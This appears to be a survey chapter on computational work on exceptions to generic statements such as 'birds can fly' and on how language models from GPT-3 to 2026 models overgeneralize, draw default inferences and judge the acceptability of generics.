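All four exception templates can apply to characterizing generics. No template narrows both the concept and the property, because a sentence that does, such as "penguins can't fly long distances", leaves open whether penguins can fly short ones.

Given the generic "birds can fly", a parser first identifies the concept, relation and property. The system then collects types of bird from ConceptNet and from OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which adds descriptive subtypes that ConceptNet often lacks, such as "young Arctic fox" for foxes. If "penguins" is on the list, the system builds a prompt from the generic, a connecting word such as "however" and the opening words "penguins can't".

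GPT-2, a smaller and older model, completes the sentence, guided by an algorithm called NeuroLogic A*esque. The algorithm keeps several possible continuations at once, looks a few steps ahead, and favours those that are probable and likely to satisfy the template, here by including a form of "fly". The system ranks the results by fluency and by another model's score for how strongly they contradict the generic.

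At this point the system hasn't checked which birds are flightless, so it may just as easily produce "sparrows can't fly". The researchers trained the first filter, a classifier, on 6,011 human-labelled outputs to reject sentences that are false, like this one, or too vague, such as "Birds can do things". A second filter checks whether a true sentence is a valid exception or instantiation. On test examples, the filters agreed with the human labels 75% to 77% of the time.

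The system produced 52,768 sentences for 653 generics. The first filter left 28,317 and the second 18,859, of which 12,562 were instantiations and 6,297 were exceptions. Exceptions are harder to generate, since only 21% of the attempts passed both filters, compared with 55% for instantiations. Without the control over GPT-2's wording, the system produced only 7,307 different sentences, and a smaller share of them passed the second filter.

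People then judged the top-ranked sentences. The comparison system was GPT-3, which received three examples of each template:

| Share of top-ranked sentences judged valid | GPT-3 | 2022 system |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | 0.517 | 0.632 |
| Instantiations | 0.758 | 0.911 |

The researchers say that they did not try to get the best results from GPT-3, and unlike their own system it received no list of subtypes. The averages also don't show how weak their system was at the kind of exception that gives the paper its title. In a breakdown of about 1,400 exceptions, only 73 came from the two templates with "can't" or another negation. Of these, 47% were valid for the "penguins can't fly" template and 30% for the "birds can't soar" template. Nearly all the other exceptions named an alternative property, as in "semiautomatics can be used for target practice", which the system offered as an exception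 to guns being used for hunting.

### Exceptions and natural language inference

The model that helps rank the sentences performs a standard task called natural language inference. Given two statements, it labels the second an entailment if it follows from the first, a contradiction if it conflicts with the first, and neutral otherwise. Keeping only the exceptions it labelled as contradictions raised their precision from 0.632 to 0.839.

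This filter is useful, but Allaway and colleagues argue that it works because the model makes a systematic mistake. "Penguins can't fly" contradicts "all birds can fly" but is compatible with "birds can fly", so the correct label is neutral. Their evidence is indirect, since it comes from the filter's effect rather than a count of wrong labels. Whether the label is wrong also depends on background knowledge, because they define a contradiction as a statement that is unlikely to be true given the premise. Someone who knew only that birds can fly and that penguins are birds might well think it unlikely that penguins can't fly.

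Even the correct label loses information, because "Penguins cannot fly", which is known to be true, and "Tweety bird can fly", which may or may not be true, are both neutral with respect to "birds can fly". The researchers therefore call for finer distinctions than the three standard labels.

### The 2024 criticism and the role of focus

In their 2024 article, Allaway and colleagues identify two problems with the earlier approach. First, someone has to assign every new generic to a category and choose one interpretation when several may be possible. This is difficult and limits how many generics the system can handle. Second, the old definitions allow odd exceptions. The "birds can't soar" template also allows "birds can't fly above 20,000 feet", which few people would regard as an exception to "birds can fly".

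Their replacement, a framework called GenerIX, gives every generic three readings using the linguistic notion of focus, the part of a sentence that a speaker stresses. With no special stress, "Birds can fly" is about what birds can do, so penguins are an exception. Someone might instead say "BIRDS can fly" to correct a child who thinks squirrels can. The exceptions to that claim are other animals that can fly, such as bats.

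To express the difference, the framework splits a generic into a restrictor, which says what the claim ranges over, and a scope, which says what the claim attributes to it. An unspecified operator, Gen, stands where "all" or "most" would otherwise go:

Gen x [restrictor(x)] [scope(x)]

With no special stress, the restrictor is "x is a bird" and the scope is "x can fly". When "birds" is stressed, the restrictor becomes "x is a relevant alternative and can fly" and the scope "x is a bird". The relevance condition excludes things nobody in the conversation has in mind. For instance, if someone says "CATS are cute" in a discussion of animals, cute headbands are not a counterexample.

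One rule then covers all the readings. An instantiation satisfies both the restrictor and the scope, while an exception satisfies the restrictor but not the scope. The article illustrates the readings with three generics:

| Reading | Generic | Instantiation | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | "Birds can fly" | "Owls can fly" | "Penguins can't fly" |
| Focus on the concept | "PERU has alpacas" | "The Andes in Peru have alpacas" | "Chile has alpacas" |
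| Focus on the property | "Elephants eat TREES" | "Elephants eat Baobab trees" | "Elephants eat grasses" |

Only the first row gives an exception in the everyday sense, a member of the kind that lacks the property, which the article calls a default exception. The other two rows give an alternative kind or an alternative property, and these count against a generic only if the speaker meant to single something out. Only default exceptions matter for a program that has to decide whether Polly can fly.

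### The ExempliFI generator

ExempliFI, the system that applies this framework, generates cases for all three readings instead of trying to work out which one a speaker intends. For default exceptions, it gives GPT-3 the text "Generally, birds can fly. However, some birds cannot fly. These include:" and collects the types of bird that GPT-3 lists. It uses a second prompt to get circumstances in which birds can't fly, which yields birds with a broken wing or clipped wings. For the other readings, it has GPT-3 list alternative answers to a question such as "where has alpacas", with the original generic as the first answer.

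A newer model, GPT-3.5, then checks whether each sentence is true. On 500 human-labelled sentences, about 89% of those it accepted were true, and it rejected 79% of the false ones. Trained classifiers also check the instantiations and alternatives. Default exceptions don't go through the classifiers, because a true sentence about a bird that can't fly is a default exception by construction.

The prompt about circumstances is an improvement. With it, the system can point out that chapels closed for renovation are not open to the public, an exception that no list of chapel types would contain. It can also find an exception for scavenger hunts, which have no well-known types, by suggesting one that is too difficult to be fun. But it looks for exceptions even where none exist, as with "squares have four sides".

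The resulting dataset covers 16,655 generics, 15,028 of them about animals. Its 369,835 cases consist of 139,018 instantiations and 230,817 exceptions. Only 44,724 of the exceptions are default exceptions.

### How much better the new exceptions are

For the new human evaluation, the researchers used 96 generics from the earlier set. Each of three systems supplied five exceptions and five instantiations per generic:

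| Share judged valid | GPT-3 with examples | 2022 system | ExempliFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked exceptions | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.875 |
| Top-ranked instantiations | 0.781 | 0.927 | 0.917 |
| Default exceptions | 0.492 | 0.208 | 0.942 |

Instantiations did not improve, but the share of valid default exceptions rose from 0.21 to 0.94. The older figure is based on only 24 default exceptions, out of the 2022 system's 480 exceptions, and 5 of the 24 were valid. ExempliFI produced 154, of which 145 were valid. The increase in number is at least as important as the increase in precision. Some of the 24 may also be cases such as limits on how birds fly, which the new definition deliberately excludes.

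The size of the overall improvement depends on the definition of an exception. When annotators judged the systems by the 2022 procedure, 67.0% of ExempliFI's top-ranked exceptions were valid, compared with 66.1% for GPT-3 and 58.5% for the 2022 system. The new procedure is stricter, and reasonably so, since the old one accepted "a jungle gym could be a great place to get hurt" as an exception to the claim that a jungle gym can be a great place to work out. Still, the researchers designed the new procedure around the same definitions as ExempliFI, which probably favours ExempliFI.

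Annotators also found the task difficult. Their agreement in the new evaluation averaged 0.31 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance as Krippendorff's alpha does. Part of the difficulty was deciding what counts as a separate alternative, such as whether a phone is an alternative to a camera when most phones contain one. In a separate set of 221 default exceptions about animals, kappa was only 0.08, although annotators gave the same answer 66% of the time. Most of the dataset is about animals, so the figure of 0.94 may not apply to all of it. The researchers warn that annotators who tend to accept default exceptions would inflate ExempliFI's score.

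### Exceptions as answers to stereotypes

Many stereotypes are generics. "Scots are drunkards" extends a bad quality from a few people to a whole group, and as with other generics, people can accept it despite counterexamples. In *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning*, Allaway, Taneja and colleagues (2023) tested whether exceptions could help answer such claims. They took 227 pairs of an offensive post and the stereotype it implies, and generated five replies to each. Two named individuals or subgroups who don't fit the stereotype. One attributed the quality to another group, as in "Americans can also be drunkards", one attributed it to "lots of people", and one called for tolerance.

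Crowd workers acting as content moderators chose the reply about "lots of people" most often and the direct exceptions least often. This fits earlier psychological research in which people dismissed individuals who didn't match a stereotype as special cases. Many of the direct exceptions were also wrong. For instance, the system listed Michael Jackson and Ryan Reynolds as Ethiopians. Leaving out the replies that workers marked as incorrect did not change the order of preference, but the study did not test carefully chosen exceptions.

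For a follow-up study, *Beyond Denouncing Hate* (2023), Mun, Vianna and colleagues, including Allaway and Leslie, wrote six kinds of reply by hand for each of ten stereotypes. Counterexamples now came third, behind replies that named other qualities of the group and replies that stressed how varied all people are. Attributing the quality to another group was less popular. The two studies used different stereotypes and different sets of replies, so they don't show that accuracy alone made the difference. Both measured which reply seemed convincing to a moderator, not whether it changed the mind of someone who holds the stereotype.

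Mun and colleagues came closer to that question with comments from a Reddit forum where people mark the replies that changed their view. Counterexamples appeared in 43.6% of these persuasive comments, only slightly more than the 42.3% of all the comments they studied. They appeared in 31.5% of the replies that GPT-4 wrote to the same posts, and in 11.4% of those by Alpaca, a smaller model. GPT-4 also denounced the post more often than the persuasive human commenters did (55.6% against 32.6%), but this comparison is unreliable because GPT-4 also did the labelling, and its F1 against expert labels on denunciations was 0.46, hardly better than the 0.44 for answering "no" every time.

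The large collections of exceptions contain little that could help here, because Allaway and colleagues excluded generics about groups of people, such as nationalities and professions, from the 2022 system's data. They were concerned that the system would generate stereotypes, and they thought it could not recognize what such generics imply. For example, a good answer to "girls wear dresses" might be "boys wear dresses, too", which makes sense only as a reply to the unstated claim that only girls do. The 2024 framework can represent that answer as an exception to "GIRLS wear dresses", but the researchers again left out generics about people because they had no method for checking the output for bias.

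## How language models reason with generics, 2024 to 2026

People often accept "all ducks lay eggs" because "ducks lay eggs" sounds true. In experiments that Sarah-Jane Leslie, Sangeet Khemlani and Sam Glucksberg published in 2011, adults accepted the "all" sentence on about half of trials. Participants who had just judged that male ducks do not lay eggs still accepted it on almost 20% of trials. This mistake is called generic overgeneralization. Leslie takes it as evidence for her view that generics are the default, since people under pressure fall back on the generic even when the sentence contains "all".

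In their 2024 article, Allaway and colleagues used the exceptions their ExempliFI system had generated to test whether language models make the same mistake. They expected models to make it because models learn from text that people wrote.

### Two tests of overgeneralization

The main test gave a model a sentence with a gap, such as "[blank] birds can fly", and asked for the five best quantifiers to fill it. The researchers counted an answer as an overgeneralization if it included "all" or "every". They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 10,488 generics about animals. They then repeated the test with an exception in the prompt: "Birds can fly. However, penguins cannot fly. Therefore, [blank] birds can fly."

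All four models overgeneralized to some degree. Showing the exception substantially reduced overgeneralization in GPT-4 but increased it in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Unlike those two models, people overgeneralize less when reminded of exceptions, though they don't stop entirely.

In a second test, which followed the psychology experiments more closely, three of the models answered separate yes-or-no questions about 1,000 of the generics. GPT-3 was left out because OpenAI had retired it. A model overgeneralized if it accepted both a universal claim, such as "all birds can fly", and an exception, such as "penguins cannot fly". The two GPT models correctly rejected the universal claim and accepted the exception for 71% of the generics. The reported figures imply that they accepted both for roughly a quarter. They accepted the universal claim and rejected the exception for only about 2%, so ignorance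 of the exceptions explains little of the overgeneralization. Llama 2 was right on 26%, but it rejected both sentences in 40% of cases and gave no usable answer in another 19%, so its results are weak evidence about how it handles generics.

### Is "all" among five answers an error?

The five-quantifier test is the weaker of the two. English has few common quantifiers, and a model that lists "most", "many", "some", "few" and "all" counts as overgeneralizing just as much as one that puts "all" first. Allaway and colleagues asked for five because a model tends to repeat the same answer, and they wanted something like the variety of answers several people would give. But a model that offers "all" as its fifth suggestion hasn't endorsed "all ducks lay eggs" the way a person who says yes to that sentence has.

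The test also partly measures vocabulary. GPT-4 produced 146 different phrases made of "only" and an adjective, such as "only fertile", which suits a sentence about ducks that lay eggs. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 produced fewer than 50. A model that can't produce such phrases is more likely to use "all". Some models may also handle quantifiers poorly in general. Collacciani, Rambelli and Bolognesi (2024), in *Quantifying Generalizations*, found that language models were not strongly sensitive to quantifiers.

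"All" is harder to justify when the prompt has just named birds that can't fly, so the increase in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 probably reflects a real difficulty. The yes-or-no test gives better evidence that overgeneralization occurs, because accepting both sentences is contradictory. The researchers say they wanted to find out whether the effect ever appears, and that different prompts could change its size.

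### Does a Yeb have horns?

The article's other experiment concerns property inheritance, the step from "birds can fly" and "Polly is a bird" to "Polly can fly". The researchers replaced Polly with a nonsense kind, so that a model could not rely on what it already knew:

- Premises: "Sheep have horns. A Yeb is a sheep."
- Conclusion: "Therefore, a Yeb has horns."
- Question: "Does the conclusion logically follow from the premises?"

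A second version has the conclusion "a Yeb does not have horns". Half the questions also include an intermediate kind, so that a Yeb is a bighorn sheep and a bighorn sheep is a sheep. The harder set adds an exception unrelated to the Yeb, namely that sheep whose horns have been removed for safety reasons are sheep without horns.

The researchers built 4,000 simple questions and 4,000 harder ones from 1,000 generics. They counted a model as endorsing inheritance if it answered "yes" to the positive conclusion or "no" to the negative one:

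| Share endorsing inheritance | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 88.7% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
| With an exception, overall | 26.7% | 35.9% | 84.5% |
| With an exception, "yes" to "has horns" | 11.6% | 16.4% | 72.7% |
| With an exception, "no" to "does not have horns" | 41.7% | 55.4% | 96.4% |

These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt asks what "logically" follows. "Sheep have horns" allows for hornless sheep, so in strict deduction nothing follows about a Yeb, and answering "yes" to the positive conclusion is an error, though it is sensible as an everyday default inference. Allaway and colleagues read the "yes" as a sign that the models treat the generic as an "all" statement, which is right only if the models answered the prompt as a question about deduction. The researchers did check the wording on some handmade examples.

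A "no" to the negative conclusion is correct on both readings, so it doesn't show whether a model predicts that the Yeb will have horns or treats the premises as inconclusive. A perfect logician would answer "no" to every question, never endorsing inheritance, and would still score 50% on the combined measure.

The clearest errors are the "yes" answers to the negative conclusion, that a Yeb does not have horns. With the exception added, GPT-3.5 gave this answer in 58.2% of cases, GPT-3 in 44.7% and GPT-4 in 3.7%. The conclusion follows neither by deduction nor by default, since nothing in the premises suggests that anyone removed the Yeb's horns. As a charitable explanation, the researchers suggest that people usually mention things for a reason, so a listener might assume that the hornless sheep have some bearing on the Yeb. Studies of human reasoning have also found that the choice and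 number of exceptions affect whether people infer that a property is inherited. This explanation of the models' answers is still a guess.

### Evidence that strengthens or weakens an inference

All of these models are now several generations old, and none of the later studies discussed here repeats the 2024 tests on a current one, though they approach the same questions in other ways. McKeown is an author of only one of these studies, DEFREASING. Allaway is an author of DEFREASING, VISaGE, and three papers on generics in ordinary text. Other researchers wrote the rest.

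Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, avoided the word "logically". They gave a model some premises and a conclusion, added a piece of information, and asked whether the conclusion was now more likely, less likely or unaffected. The dataset has 94,671 such questions on 8,726 generics about animals. In one example, cats sleep in trees, a Wumox is a cat, and the conclusion is that Wumoxes sleep in trees. The table shows the accuracy of two of the twelve models for each kind of added information:

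| Added information | Expected answer | Llama 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopards are cats and sleep in trees | more likely | 99.9% | 1.0% |
| Koalas are not cats and sleep in trees | more likely | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Cheetahs are cats and don't sleep in trees | less likely | 94.2% | 77.5% |
| Dogs are not cats and don't sleep in trees | no impact | 0.0% | 100% |
| Cats sleep in beds | no impact | 2.1% | 99.8% |

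Llama 3 had the highest macro-F1, 0.635, although it almost never labeled irrelevant information "no impact". A model that never uses that label can score at most 0.67, because its F1 is zero on one of the three labels. GPT-4, which the researchers tested on only 200 of the generics to save money, had the opposite bias and scored 0.42. GPT-4o performed much the same.

People don't answer the leopard question the way GPT-4 did, though one could defend its answer, since the premises already state that cats sleep in trees. Human annotators judged 390 of the questions, and outside the koala and cheetah types their answers matched the expected ones 96% of the time. They agreed with each other much less on those two types. For instance, "moose that have lost their teeth do not have teeth" counts in the dataset as evidence against inferring that a new kind of moose has teeth, but some annotators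 saw toothless moose as a special case with no bearing on other moose.

The dataset therefore treats exceptions differently from the 2024 article, where the hornless sheep were a distraction that a formal reasoner should ignore. The two standards are compatible, because an exception can make someone less confident of a conclusion without making them give it up. But a model that changes its answer after seeing an exception may look worse by the article's standard and better by the dataset's.

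When the exception does apply, the conclusion should become less likely. For example, if a Wumox is a cheetah and cheetahs don't sleep in trees, it is less likely that the Wumox sleeps in trees. Eight of the twelve models were right on such questions at least 88% of the time, including GPT-4 at 97%. Part of this success may come from a shortcut, because most models answered "less likely" more often when the added information contained the word "not".

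### Default inference and strict deduction

The philosophers Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated the two readings of the Yeb question. They tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning, with 20 examples of each pattern and matching versions with nonsense words. On the 15 patterns that experts consider uncontroversial, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0% and the version of GPT-4 from the 2024 article 93.5%; guessing would give 50%. These scores are much higher than those on DEFREASING, but the task is easier because it asks only whether one can reasonably draw a conclusion.

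For eight patterns, the researchers also asked the models whether the conclusion follows deductively. In the simplest pattern, which corresponds to the basic Yeb question, the models averaged 80.5% on default inference but only 25.1% on deduction, because they usually answered "yes" when the correct answer was "no". This supports the 2024 finding that models accept inheritance from a generic even when prompted to use strict logic. The results don't show why, but the models may treat generics as "all" statements, fail to distinguish the two questions, or simply tend to answer "yes".

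The effect of irrelevant exceptions seems more limited than in 2024. In one pattern, the premises are that heavy blocks are on the table, blocks A and B are heavy, and A is not on the table. A reasoner should still infer that B is on the table. Most of the newer and larger models did, although one version of GPT-4o performed at chance and Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well below chance. The failures of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the Yeb questions therefore don't generalize to stronger models.

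Asking for step-by-step reasoning often made the results worse. Among models that scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by 11 points on average, though both versions of GPT-4o improved. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read a sample of the wrong answers and found some that treated exceptions as refuting the generic and others that accepted only deductive logic. The study predates most models trained to reason at length, so it can't show how they would perform. *DERELAB* (2026) describes a harder format, in which new facts arrive one at a time during a conversation and the model has to work out whether each one should change its conclusion.

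### Generics in ordinary text

The 2024 tests used short sentences about animals and judged models by their answers to prompts. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues objected to both practices in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024). Small changes in a prompt can alter the answer, and the training that turns a model into an assistant may distort how it represents ordinary language. The team instead collected 2,873 generic and quantified sentences from websites and Reddit, along with the surrounding text, and measured how well three Mistral models predicted the sentences.

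Their measure is surprisal, which is high when a model finds a word improbable. For "tigers have stripes", they put "all", "most" and "some" in front of the sentence in turn and compared the average surprisal of the words that express the property:

H = −(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> log p(t<sub>i</sub> | everything before t<sub>i</sub>)

Here t<sub>i</sub> is one of the n tokens of the property, in this case "stripes". The quantifier with the lowest H fits best. "All" and "most" each fitted best for about 40% of the generics, and "some" for about 18%. The researchers suggest that the high share for "all" may reflect overgeneralization, but some of these generics, such as "omnivores eat both plants and animals", are true of every member. Separating the two explanations would require labeling which generics have exceptions.

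Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from their follow-up study of thousands of natural sentences. In *Generics are not quantificational* (2026), they argue from language-model probabilities that generics contain no hidden quantifier. If they are right, the five-quantifier test of 2024 has a deeper problem, because no word in the gap would keep the original sentence's meaning. "All" would still be a worse choice than "most" for birds that fly, but the test would partly measure how models respond when no available answer is correct.

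The 2024 test sentences were unusual compared with those in the group's larger corpus. MGen, which Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2025) present in *MGEN*, contains about 3.2 million generics and almost a million sentences with one of 11 quantifiers. The generics average 16.65 words, whereas the examples that linguists and philosophers discuss usually have fewer than five. The most common content word in MGen's generics is "people". The 2024 tests included no generics about people, so they did not test the kind that writers use most and where overgeneralization could do the most harm.

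### "Bears", "all bears" and "some bears"

If models confused generics with "all" statements, they should draw the same inferences from both. Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) tested this in *Bears, all bears, and some bears* by adapting an experiment with adults and four-year-old children. They told a model that bears, all bears or some bears have an invented property, such as being "daxable", and asked whether a particular bear has it. The bear appeared in a picture or, in the text version, as "my bear".

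The researchers first checked that the models could recognize the animals and understood "all" and "some". Of ten models that process both images and text, only the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL passed. Many of the others answered "no" when asked whether all the objects in a scene had a certain property, even though they all did. This is another reason to doubt that models in the 2024 tests always used "all" as a person would.

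Both remaining models gave "yes" the highest probability after "all bears", followed by "bears" and then "some bears", the same order people show. In the middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, sentences with "every bear" and "all bears" also had representations similar to each other and distinct from those of generics, so the difference isn't just one of wording. These results limit the 2024 claim that models conflate generics with "all". A model can give "yes" a slightly lower probability after a generic than after an "all" statement and still answer "yes" to both, and a yes-or-no test records only the answers. However, the results come from two small models of one family, and they don't show how models handle known exceptions, because the properties were invented.

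*VISaGE* (Frank and Allaway, 2025) tested models on images of typical and exceptional members of categories. Such models learn from pictures and text that belong together, so they tend to treat any picture as relevant to the question. When the picture didn't fit the text, the models' understanding of the general concept got worse. As with the hornless sheep, information that should make no difference changed the answer.

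### Why models accept some generics and reject others

The most recent study, from October 2026, examines generics themselves rather than inference. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including two reasoning models from 2026, to rate 84 generics with existing human ratings and 732 natural ones from the 2024 collection of web and Reddit sentences. The two main factors they examined were prevalence, which is how common a property is within a kind, and cue validity, which is how strongly the property points to that kind rather than to similar ones. For example, having a mane points to lions among animals, but being male does not.

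For generics that describe a feature, earlier research had fitted a formula to people's ratings:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A is acceptability and C is cue validity, both from −3 to 3, and P is prevalence from 0 to 100. The last term makes prevalence matter less when cue validity is high. If a property's cue validity is 2, raising its prevalence from 10 to 90 raises the predicted acceptability by 1.6 points, from 0.71 to 2.31. If its cue validity is −1, the same change raises it by 4 points, from −2.47 to 1.53. So people tend to accept a generic about a rare property if the property is distinctive, as with mosquitoes and malaria.

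Prevalence and cue validity affected the models' ratings in the same direction as people's, though less clearly. On the 64 of the 84 generics that describe a feature, the two factors together accounted for 55% of the variation in people's ratings but only 3% to 42% in each model's. The models also preferred properties that are characteristic of a kind. Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, even though most Canadians are right-handed.

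The models did not accept rare properties more readily when the properties were dangerous or striking, although Leslie's account predicts that people do. The models could identify which properties were striking, but this had almost no effect on which generics they accepted. It is uncertain whether people differ from the models here, since a 2026 experiment found that danger affected people's judgements only when a property was moderately common.

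The strongest factor was whether a model judged the statement factually accurate, though asking whether "ducks lay eggs" is accurate is close to asking whether it is acceptable. Models still rejected up to a quarter of the statements they rated accurate. In several models, a separate judgement that a statement claims too much lowered its acceptability further. These models are therefore somewhat sensitive to overgeneralization, at least when they rate a generic rather than an "all" sentence.

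Abassy and colleagues then tested whether these factors influence the ratings or are only correlated with them. For each factor, they found a corresponding direction in the internal values of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and pushed the values along it while the model read the question. Pushing towards "accurate" raised the expected rating by 0.59 to 2.50 points, depending on the model, while a random push of the same size changed it by at most 0.11. Pushing towards "claims too much" lowered the expected rating in all six models.
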